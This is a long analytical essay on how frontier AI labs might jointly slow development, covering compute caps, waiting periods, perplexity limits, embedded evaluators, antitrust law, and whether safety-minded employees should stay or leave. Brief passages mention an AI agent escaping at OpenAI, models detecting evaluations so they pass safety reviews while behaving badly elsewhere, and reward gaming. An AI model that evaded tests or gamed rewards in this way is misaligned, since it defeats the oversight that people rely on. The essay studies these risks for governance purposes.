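An agreement could cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, including both experiments and the AI systems that work as researchers. Lifland and the AI Futures Project prefer this to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. The main advantage of a cap is that nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous. Labs also already know how much computing power they use for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how computing power is allocated, what share of research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. In Gan's model, cutting capability research to 10 percent of computing power at all three labs lowers the risk from 75 to 52 percent.

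A fixed cap on computing power, however, restricts research less over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argues that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such efficiency gains. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a fixed cap would allow twice as much research after one year and four times as much after two. To hold research steady, the cap would have to halve every year too.

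Labs could also relabel research as other work. When a company serves a model to customers, it can learn from their requests how to improve the next one, and an agent that fixes a product's code may be improving the code that trains models. An evaluator inside the lab could catch the obvious cases, but good-faith disagreements about what counts as research would be harder to settle. There would be many of them, because the same chips can do all of this work in a single day.

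**Waiting periods.** Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could then extend the wait substantially. He wants to separate ordinary uses of AI in a lab from a loop in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. During the wait, the lab could still use the new model for safety research, so alignment researchers would benefit from it first.

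Lifland estimates that if this began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Both estimates are medians of very wide distributions. The second milestone is delayed more because the lab's research tools are always at least 60 days out of date, which matters little until models improve a lot in two months.

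Based on the model's estimate for a one-month delay, a four-month delay at every lab would lower Gan's 75 percent risk to about 65 percent at best. That is far more than any lab has achieved alone. Lifland's group welcomes the idea but wants a longer delay, because this one would slow the takeoff much less than the group thinks necessary.

As Lifland says, it is generous to assume that the rule covers every small improvement, because Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. If "significantly" meant ten points on some index, and each upgrade were compared with the one before it, a lab could make three upgrades of four points each without waiting. To prevent this, the agency would need to compare each upgrade with the last model that completed its wait. The third upgrade would then be twelve points ahead and would trigger the rule.

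The law would have another gap if an American lab released its new model to the public during the wait. A Chinese lab could start using the model for capability research the same day, while the American lab still could not. To close this gap, the law would have to delay the release too, or the company would have to keep certain customers from using the model for AI research. Labs already find it hard to stop distillation, so restricting customers looks unreliable.

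**Safety-based rules** would let a lab train or use a model only if it can show that the model is safe enough. In principle everyone wants this, because it would slow down dangerous models and leave safe ones alone. It would also reward alignment research, since better safety would let a lab move sooner.

The hard part is deciding which models to block. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block a model but doubts that it can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Anthropic's experience supports Lifland's doubt, since ambiguous test results were one reason it rewrote its safety policy in February. If a company with full access to its model can't tell how dangerous the model is, a regulator that must defend its decision in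 court will find it harder.

The evidence may also become less reliable as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next models to be better at detecting when someone is testing or training them, and the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test would pass the safety review even if it behaves badly elsewhere. A compute cap avoids this problem because a chip's running time doesn't depend on whether the model detects an evaluation.

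### OpenAI's perplexity limit

OpenAI's proposal began with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days before Altman and Brockman's statement. In it, Pachocki argued that labs should compare their models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's own scores.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. If a model gave three actual tokens probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 percent, the terms would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and its log-perplexity would be their average, 0.77. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to giving the right token about a 50 percent chance in a typical case.

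Pachocki thinks progress in prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. Extrapolating from recent models, he expects more transformative abilities when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that labs commit not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

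Labs may have little time to agree on such a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from the company's codebase. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken almost eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate it would take less than seven weeks, which is not long enough to invent a new way of monitoring AI. The limit would therefore have to be set before the window, and labs would have to expect to wait when they reached it.

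The acceleration isn't certain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the curve. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Someone who sets a limit at 0.70 is therefore guessing which abilities appear on either side of it.

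Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

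His first objection is that loss leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives the scores of several models on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
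| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz finds that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a loss limit could have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

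Kaplan also argues that labs could change the number by choosing a different training setup or test format. And if the limit applied only to pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Mills's sources similarly warn that reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their rewards. A badly chosen limit could fail to slow the race and also make the models harder to trust.

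A limit on loss per token could also treat labs unequally, because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, so a rule against going below 0.70 would stop the second lab and let the first continue.

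Labs could make their loss measurements comparable. They could divide the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how a model splits up words, and an outside organization could keep a test text secret so that no lab could train on it. Until then, labs measure loss on their own code, and only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and he offered to share data with OpenAI. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but they are harder to measure accurately. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was so uncertain that if a rule had set the limit at twice the historical rate, nobody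 could have said whether Anthropic had broken it. Perplexity can be measured precisely but doesn't capture everything that matters, so it could serve as an early warning that triggers a closer look, and the decision to stop could be based on other evidence.

### Evaluators inside the lab

An agreement would also need someone to confirm the numbers. In Amodei's plan, evaluators embedded in a lab would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic wants the evaluators to come from several organizations and have access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'.

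An observer inside a lab can see whether it is secretly training a stronger model and how it divides its chips, which an outsider who tests only a finished model can't. Every other part of Amodei's plan depends on having someone inside. A compute cap requires someone to measure how much computing power the lab uses, and a waiting period requires someone to notice which model the researchers are using.

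METR's work at Anthropic in October was an early trial, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR freely published its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

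The details that would convince OpenAI that Anthropic had slowed down, such as which experiments Anthropic was running, would often also help OpenAI catch up. One way to avoid this problem is to show rivals an evaluator's verdict without the evidence. If the same organization worked inside two labs under the same rules, it could tell each whether the other had kept to its cap and reveal nothing else. Both labs would need to trust the evaluator, and a lab that could cancel the arrangement at will would have some influence over it.

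Even full access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about what it showed. Evaluators will be most reliable on questions of fact, such as how many chips a training run used, and least reliable on whether a model is safe.

### What the White House Accord contains

Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signers were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

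- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

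The third layer brings every signer closer to Amodei's first step, but its auditors only visit, whereas his step calls for evaluators who stay. The reports go to the company's own board, and rivals learn nothing unless the company chooses to publish them, so they can't supply the assurance that a joint slowdown would need.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. It sets no limit on the speed of development, so a lab could comply fully while racing.

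The accord's most useful provision for pacing may be the companies' modest commitment to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that a discussion of perplexity could further this goal. The accord therefore gives six companies, including the two that have said least about slowing down, a reason to meet and discuss a limit.

### Antitrust law

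Antitrust law limits what lab leaders may agree on. Amodei warned in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support. The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to delay their products is the sort of agreement the law is meant to prevent, because it deprives customers of a better product. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, and customers who prove that they lost money can recover three times their losses.

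Good intentions offer limited protection under antitrust law. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was unreasonable. A lab that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing endangers the public would be making a similar argument. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. An important difference is that the carmakers' delay made people less safe, while an AI delay would be meant to protect them, but nobody knows how a court would weigh that.

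Antitrust law still allows a lab to slow down on its own, even in response to a rival's slowdown. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, and they may usually set joint testing standards, which courts judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Labs run less legal risk if each adopts the same limit separately than if they all sign a contract, which may help explain why Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as a measure that labs "could individually use". However, a court can still infer an agreement from public signals and private meetings.

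The safest way to avoid antitrust liability is a statute. If Congress imposed a waiting period, labs could obey it without making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt a specific pacing agreement. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Informal support from the White House wouldn't be enough, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' informal approval doesn't make a forbidden agreement legal.

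The promise most likely to get labs to stop waiting for one another is one in which each agrees to stop once all the others have signed. Many of the labs' own employees have asked for this, but it is an agreement among competitors to hold back, so the labs would be taking a legal risk if they made it without government approval.

### What the United States has agreed with China

No American law would bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on very little about the pace of AI. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote.

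A hotline could keep one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, and it gives officials on both sides a reason to know each other. But it is meant for incidents that have already begun. It doesn't limit training or show either government how far the other's labs have progressed.

Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, three bills aimed at slowing China down. The controls protect the American lead, which would let American labs slow down without falling behind. Lifting them is also the concession China would be most likely to ask for in return for limiting its own labs, so a negotiator may eventually have to choose between keeping them and trading them.

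How soon an agreement with China is needed depends on how long a delay people want. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period to cause a delay of at most about five months, which would fit within a nine-month lead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September would not fit unless export controls and a crackdown on distillation slowed Chinese labs as well. For the many years that Lifland's group thinks necessary, a hotline would be only a small first step, and the two countries would need a treaty with inspections.

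### A test for a leader's stance

An employee deciding how seriously to take an executive's support for slowing down can ask whether the company has given anything up for it, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the company would accept terms written by a rival.

| Step | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | Whose terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at Davos | None | Nothing | None offered |
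| White House Accord | Audits and a board committee | Little, unless companies publish the results | Shared by all six signers |
| OpenAI's perplexity scores | Rivals learn where it stands | The trend, but not the test text | OpenAI's, with room for other measures |
| Anthropic's work with METR | An outsider sees its secrets | METR's conclusions, but not most of the evidence | Anthropic's |

Developers can easily overstate what they sacrifice for safety. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is probably true, but an agent had escaped, so the company would have had to stop anyway. Altman said that month that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay didn't mean giving up the money. The published scores are better evidence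 of sacrifice, because nothing forced OpenAI to help its competitors by releasing them.

The question about a rival's terms is the hardest test to pass, and a company's objections to those terms can be both correct and convenient for it. Anthropic has a selfish reason to dislike a limit on loss per token, because it would look closer to the limit than it is. But the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 would weaken the case for that limit just as much if someone else had made it. To his credit, besides objecting, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and named other measures. OpenAI now faces the same question, since a limit that counted reinforcement learning would cover progress that OpenAI's own measure leaves out.

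An executive who won't discuss the terms of an agreement may be following a lawyer's advice about antitrust. That excuse doesn't apply to legislation, so employees can ask which bill their company would support if it took effect tomorrow, and with what numbers in it. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, while Anthropic's own experiment uses 14 days.

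## Whether one employee should stay or leave

Most employees have no say in which law their company supports, but they control their own work. Safety-minded staff (employees of a frontier lab who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want that risk to determine the pace of work) can stay, leave, or move to a different job at the same lab. The choice should depend on how the risk would change if they left. This is a separate question from whether the lab should exist, since a job can be useful even if the company is harmful, or vice versa.

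### What one person changes

An employee can affect the risk in at least six ways:

- They add speed to the frontier.
- They do safety work.
- They influence the lab's decisions.
- They learn things that outsiders can't.
- They lend the lab credibility, especially if outsiders trust their judgment.
- They give up some freedom to speak.

An employee's replaceability is the degree to which someone else would take over their capability and safety work if they left. If a replacement would do 80 percent of a researcher's work, the researcher's departure removes only the other 20 percent, so only that 20 percent counts for or against staying. Influence and credibility are harder to hand over because they depend on what people think of that employee.

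Frontier labs have many strong applicants, so they can often replace a departing employee with someone nearly as good. But the replacement usually leaves another job, possibly at a rival, so a departure can slow the industry even when it doesn't slow the lab. AI agents make the effect of leaving harder to estimate. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes a staff member who felt they were coming to work "to put myself out of a job". An employee becomes easier to replace once an agent can do their work, but until then, a researcher who is good at directing agents gets more done and may be harder to replace.

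### What an hour of speed costs

Gan's model of three racing labs gives a rough estimate of how much speed adds to the risk of catastrophe. At full speed, one month's delay at all three labs lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. A month has about 730 hours, so bringing the frontier forward by one hour adds 0.083 / 730, or about 0.00011. The chance of getting through the takeoff without a catastrophe is 25 percent in Gan's baseline. Multiplying the two shows that the hour raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0028 percentage points.

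If a catastrophe killed everyone, that would still amount to about 230,000 expected deaths. About 7,000 people die of all causes every hour, so even if AI ended all death the moment the takeoff finished, the lives saved by arriving an hour sooner would be about a thirtieth of the expected deaths. This comparison assumes Gan's 75 percent risk and treats "catastrophe" as extinction, though Gan's definition also includes a loss of control that people might survive.

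In the model, one lab's frontier accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so an hour gained at one lab adds about 0.001 percentage points to the risk. The figure could be closer to 0.003 if rivals quickly learn the lab's methods. Under Gan's lower assumption of a 25 percent risk, an hour at one lab adds about 0.0006 points. The total risk is a third as large, but the risk added by an hour falls by less than half, because extra hazard raises the risk more when people would probably have survived without it.

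### Capability roles and safety roles

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 1,000 capability researchers and adding 10 more would speed it up by 0.5 percent. One typical researcher then speeds up the lab by 0.05 percent, or about 4.4 hours over a year.

In Gan's formulas, a month of safety research cuts the remaining hazard by about 8 percent, so an extra hour's worth early in the takeoff would lower the risk by about 0.004 percentage points if all three labs used the results, and by about 0.0014 if only one did. Suppose the lab has 200 safety researchers, and 1 percent more of them would speed up safety learning by 0.25 percent, the return Gan assumes for computing power. A typical safety researcher then adds 11 hours' worth of knowledge a year.

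The table assumes that a replacement would do 80 percent of the work, except in the second row, where a replacement would do only 20 percent:

| Role | Speed added by staying | Safety knowledge added by staying | Change in risk per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability researcher, easy to replace | 0.9 hours | None | +0.0008 |
| Capability researcher, hard to replace | 3.5 hours | None | +0.003 |
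| Safety researcher, results stay in the lab | None | 2.2 hours | −0.003 |
| Safety researcher, all three labs use the results | None | 2.2 hours | −0.009 |
| Safety researcher whose methods also speed up products | 5 hours | 2.2 hours | +0.002 |

The last row represents a common complaint on AI safety forums. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots much easier to sell. Critics add that developers can train a model to score well on a test meant to detect dangerous abilities, and that understanding models better can help make them more efficient. They conclude that most safety work at labs either helps the lab scale up or gives it an excuse to. By these numbers, a safety researcher whose results stay inside the lab does net harm if each hour's worth of safety knowledge also speeds up development by more than about 1.4 hours. If every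 lab uses the results, the limit is about 4.3 hours, so a confidentiality agreement that keeps a safety result inside one company removes two thirds of its value.

When a job mixes capability and safety work, whether the employee should stay can depend on who would replace them. Consider an engineer who speeds up the lab by 20 hours a year and adds 5 hours' worth of safety knowledge that stays there. If nobody would replace the engineer, the job would raise the risk by about 0.012 points. But if a replacement would do 90 percent of the capability work and only 20 percent of the safety work, the engineer adds just 2 hours of speed and 4 hours' worth of safety knowledge by staying, which lowers the risk by about 0.0035 points. One forum commenter, who gave AI a better than even chance of killing everyone, still advised worried capability researchers to stay because their likely replacements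 would be almost as good at the job and care much less about the danger.

None of these inputs is well known. One person who had chosen not to work on capabilities wondered how much difference the choice had made. Their ideas might have failed, or their good questions at OpenAI's lunch table might have sped up the company by 2 percent. That speedup would amount to 175 hours a year, about 40 times what the typical researcher in the example contributes.

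| Input for a capability researcher | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of speed added per year | 4.4 | 175 |
| Share a replacement wouldn't do | 5% | 80% |
| Risk added by an hour at one lab, in percentage points | 0.0006 | 0.00095 |
| Risk added per year, in percentage points | 0.0001 | 0.13 |

The high estimate is about a thousand times the low one. The true range is wider, because Gan's model could be wrong in other ways, and the sign would reverse without progress in safety research. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from helping a careful lab stay ahead of a careless one. It still helps compare jobs, since a capability researcher needs some further benefit to justify staying, while the calculation already favors staying for a safety researcher with published results.

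### Influence, credibility and speech

In Gan's baseline, a common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Someone who raised the odds of such a rule by one in 10,000 would lower the risk by about 0.007 points, which is more than the risk that eight years of easily replaceable capability work would add. Even if the rule delayed the takeoff by at most a year, the same change in the odds would lower the risk by nearly 0.003 points. For many employees, their effect on whether labs slow down together could matter more than their work, and people disagree about whether employees have a better effect from inside or outside a lab.

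People who favor staying say that capability researchers will probably take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about it. Insiders can also record objections, and they will already be in place if the company's politics change. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued in a forum discussion that an internal memo would change more minds than a public statement, which could annoy the people the researcher hoped to persuade.

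Critics reply that junior staff rarely have such influence. A lab under commercial pressure will share its most sensitive plans with senior people first, so a new hire who hopes to warn others of danger may never see the evidence. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because the company will keep them away from sensitive work afterwards. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so someone who is saving their one warning may wait too long.

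In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński address lab employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. Some of the discussion of their post was about the harm of staying silent, since officials who hear a calm technical interview with an alignment researcher may conclude that experts have things under control. One critic thought a researcher should be able to say, almost in passing, that the race is insane and everyone should stop. If a lab would no longer let a researcher speak in public after such a remark, the critic thought the researcher should probably work elsewhere, because staying would help mislead people.

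The DeepMind researcher answered that large companies normally restrict what staff say to journalists, and that public appearances were a small part of the researcher's impact. The researcher also doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask for every lab, including their own, to shut down. More than 1,000 people have since signed the July 2026 statement, though its request falls well short of a shutdown. Because so many signed and kept their jobs, staff at several labs probably have more freedom to speak than this researcher thought.

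How much harm an employee does by staying silent depends on how well known they are. An unknown engineer who says nothing misleads almost nobody. A well-known safety researcher gives the company more credibility by staying, but also gets more attention by speaking out or quitting.

### What people who left have said

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, a role close to the capability jobs in the table. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

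The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called entering the endgame of this race a "hubristic gamble" that employees of a private company should not begin over internal messages. He asked researchers to think about "what the next few years will actually feel like", and whether they would go ahead with a superintelligent training run that nobody rigorously understood. He urged them to demand different conditions rather than accept that "it's happening anyway".

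Coxon's warning probably mattered more than the loss of his work. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. But part of the impact came from people who had stayed. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and Nolan's report stresses that this time Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both still at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Confirmation from the head of alignment science made the warning hard to dismiss as a bitter former employee's complaint.

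Zarkesh, the former infrastructure lead at Anthropic, left partly because they "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, which strengthened these doubts. Seeing that rival labs shared many of Anthropic's concerns made it harder to believe that Anthropic had to stay ahead of them.

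Leaving a safety job has different effects. According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, and his work included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his 2026 resignation letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He warned that the world was in peril from several crises at once but gave few specifics about Anthropic. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he explained that he had wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet and hadn't expected so much attention. Unless someone equally good took over his work, the direct effect of his departure was probably to make the lab a little less safe. He may still have had good personal reasons to go.

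Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, which increased Anthropic's concentration of safety researchers at OpenAI's expense.

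Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team a month before Leike because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After reporters revealed such agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts he could hardly have published as freely from inside OpenAI.

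These cases don't show what usually happens after someone quits. People who leave quietly don't appear in the news, and neither do most of those who stay and prevent a bad decision.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and says Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and he thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them, including Anthropic, try to build it yet.

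He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. His job was to work on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. He concedes that most of the danger probably comes from models disobeying such a document, not from its content. But he thinks the content matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, and that a philosopher is unusually well placed to work on it. He also wanted to see firsthand the development process he had written about.

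Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a lab can study dangerous behavior in frontier models, share evidence of it and support regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that it looks less favorable to Anthropic if they would be improving safety at other labs or in government. He is also wary of stories in which Anthropic does the right thing even when doing so would cripple its business.

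But Carlsmith's decision didn't depend on that judgment. An employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so a job at a harmful lab is harmful by default. A particular person's work can still have the opposite effect, and he thinks this is true of some safety researchers at companies he trusts less than Anthropic.

In response to other objections, he says that restraining AI development from outside is important, but that the time it buys is useful only if somebody learns how to make AI safe. He accepts that he adds to an unhealthy concentration of safety researchers at one company. To protect his freedom to speak, he agreed with Anthropic before joining that only his writing about his work there would need its approval. He can publish his other views on AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he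 will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith's argument supports taking this job much better than it supports taking just any job at Anthropic. Few applicants have years of published work on the problem they would be hired to solve, or can negotiate a speech agreement before they start. Most of his reasons don't apply to an engineer who would make training runs faster.

### Linked choices

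One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities gave a different defense of staying in the discussion of Ishual and Bagiński's post. The employee thinks a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course, and sees the speed added by capability work as a drawback, but stays because giving Anthropic in particular more influence seems valuable enough to outweigh it. The employee said that if large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly, and the other side weren't certain to keep racing regardless, "I would probably quit for decision theory reasons".

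One employee's decision to stay or leave can depend on the feelings of strangers. Suppose that Ann works at Lab A and Ben at Lab B, and each thinks their own lab is the more careful one. Ann estimates that her work lowers the risk by 3 units because it helps the more careful lab lead, and raises it by 2 because it speeds up the field. If Ben's choice doesn't depend on hers, then by her estimate she lowers the risk by 1 unit if she stays.

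Now suppose Ben reasons exactly as Ann does, so that they both stay or both quit. If both stay, their efforts to get ahead cancel out, and all that remains is 4 units of risk from the extra speed. Ann should then quit, because in effect she is choosing for both of them. If there is a probability q that their choices are linked in this way, the expected effect of staying is

−1 × (1 − q) + 4 × q = 5q − 1,

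so she should quit when q is above 20 percent.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because they think people should count only what their choices cause, and Ann's resignation doesn't cause Ben's if he never hears of it. Others think that when two people follow the same reasoning, each should choose the policy that would be best for both to follow. The argument also requires Ann and Ben to decide in the same way. Ben may be as worried as Ann but decide differently, for example because he needs the salary.

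Carlsmith takes linked choices seriously but doubts they mean Anthropic should shut down. Some current and potential competitors say they will carry on regardless. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's, so its restraint wouldn't be part of a policy that everyone followed. Ann and Ben face the same problem. If their leaving together helped a reckless Lab C enough to add more than 4 units of risk, both should stay, even if each were certain what the other would do.

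When the Anthropic employee wrote the comment in 2025, they saw no sizable group at other labs who made decisions in a similar way. Since then, hundreds of people at rival labs have signed the July 2026 statement. Employees who stay because they think rival staff don't care now have a reason to check whether that is still true, although the signatures don't show that the signers would quit under the same conditions.

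### Self-deception and pay

Estimates of replaceability and speed are so uncertain that an employee can choose plausible numbers to justify almost any decision. Zarkesh recognized the full extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving. Few people leave Anthropic, so few can compare their reasoning before and after.

Carlsmith expected Anthropic's culture to influence him. He had published his main views before joining, so he and others can see how much they change, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. He didn't promise to keep his old views, since he might learn something that justified changing them.

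Money makes such changes harder to trust. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in a company whose models he would help to evaluate. The commenter thought someone in that position should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged the problem and said he would try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value.

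Another Anthropic employee wrote in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that they had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They didn't think the shares affected their decisions much, and hadn't noticed thinking about the shares when arguing for things that would cost Anthropic money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted the point.

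The pledge removes less bias than one might expect. The employee pointed out that colleagues will donate far larger sums to similar causes, so anyone who cares about those causes has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even if they own no shares. The employee also thought that friends and surroundings distort people's judgment much more than shares do, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could matter ten times as much as owning shares. If so, an employee who sold every share would still need regular contact with people outside the industry to counter that bias.

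### Moral complicity

Some people would refuse to build dangerous AI even if a replacement would do the same work the next day. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams objected that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, even when someone else would certainly do it in their place.

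George's case resembles that of a capability researcher who plans to work slowly or hopes to keep out somebody worse. It is less like that of a safety researcher, whose job is to reduce the danger, though both kinds of researcher help a company impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should directly face the possibility that it will play a part in human extinction. He still has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers are right to work at labs, morally as well as in terms of consequences.

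A person who gives complicity some weight should demand a larger expected benefit before taking a capabilities job than the calculation alone would require. But avoiding complicity can leave other people less safe if it means a good alignment researcher refuses to work where the models are. Some researchers can avoid this problem by working as embedded evaluators.

### When Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project

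Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project early in 1944 because he feared a German atomic bomb. He had convinced himself that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler. The blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his recollection: "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans."

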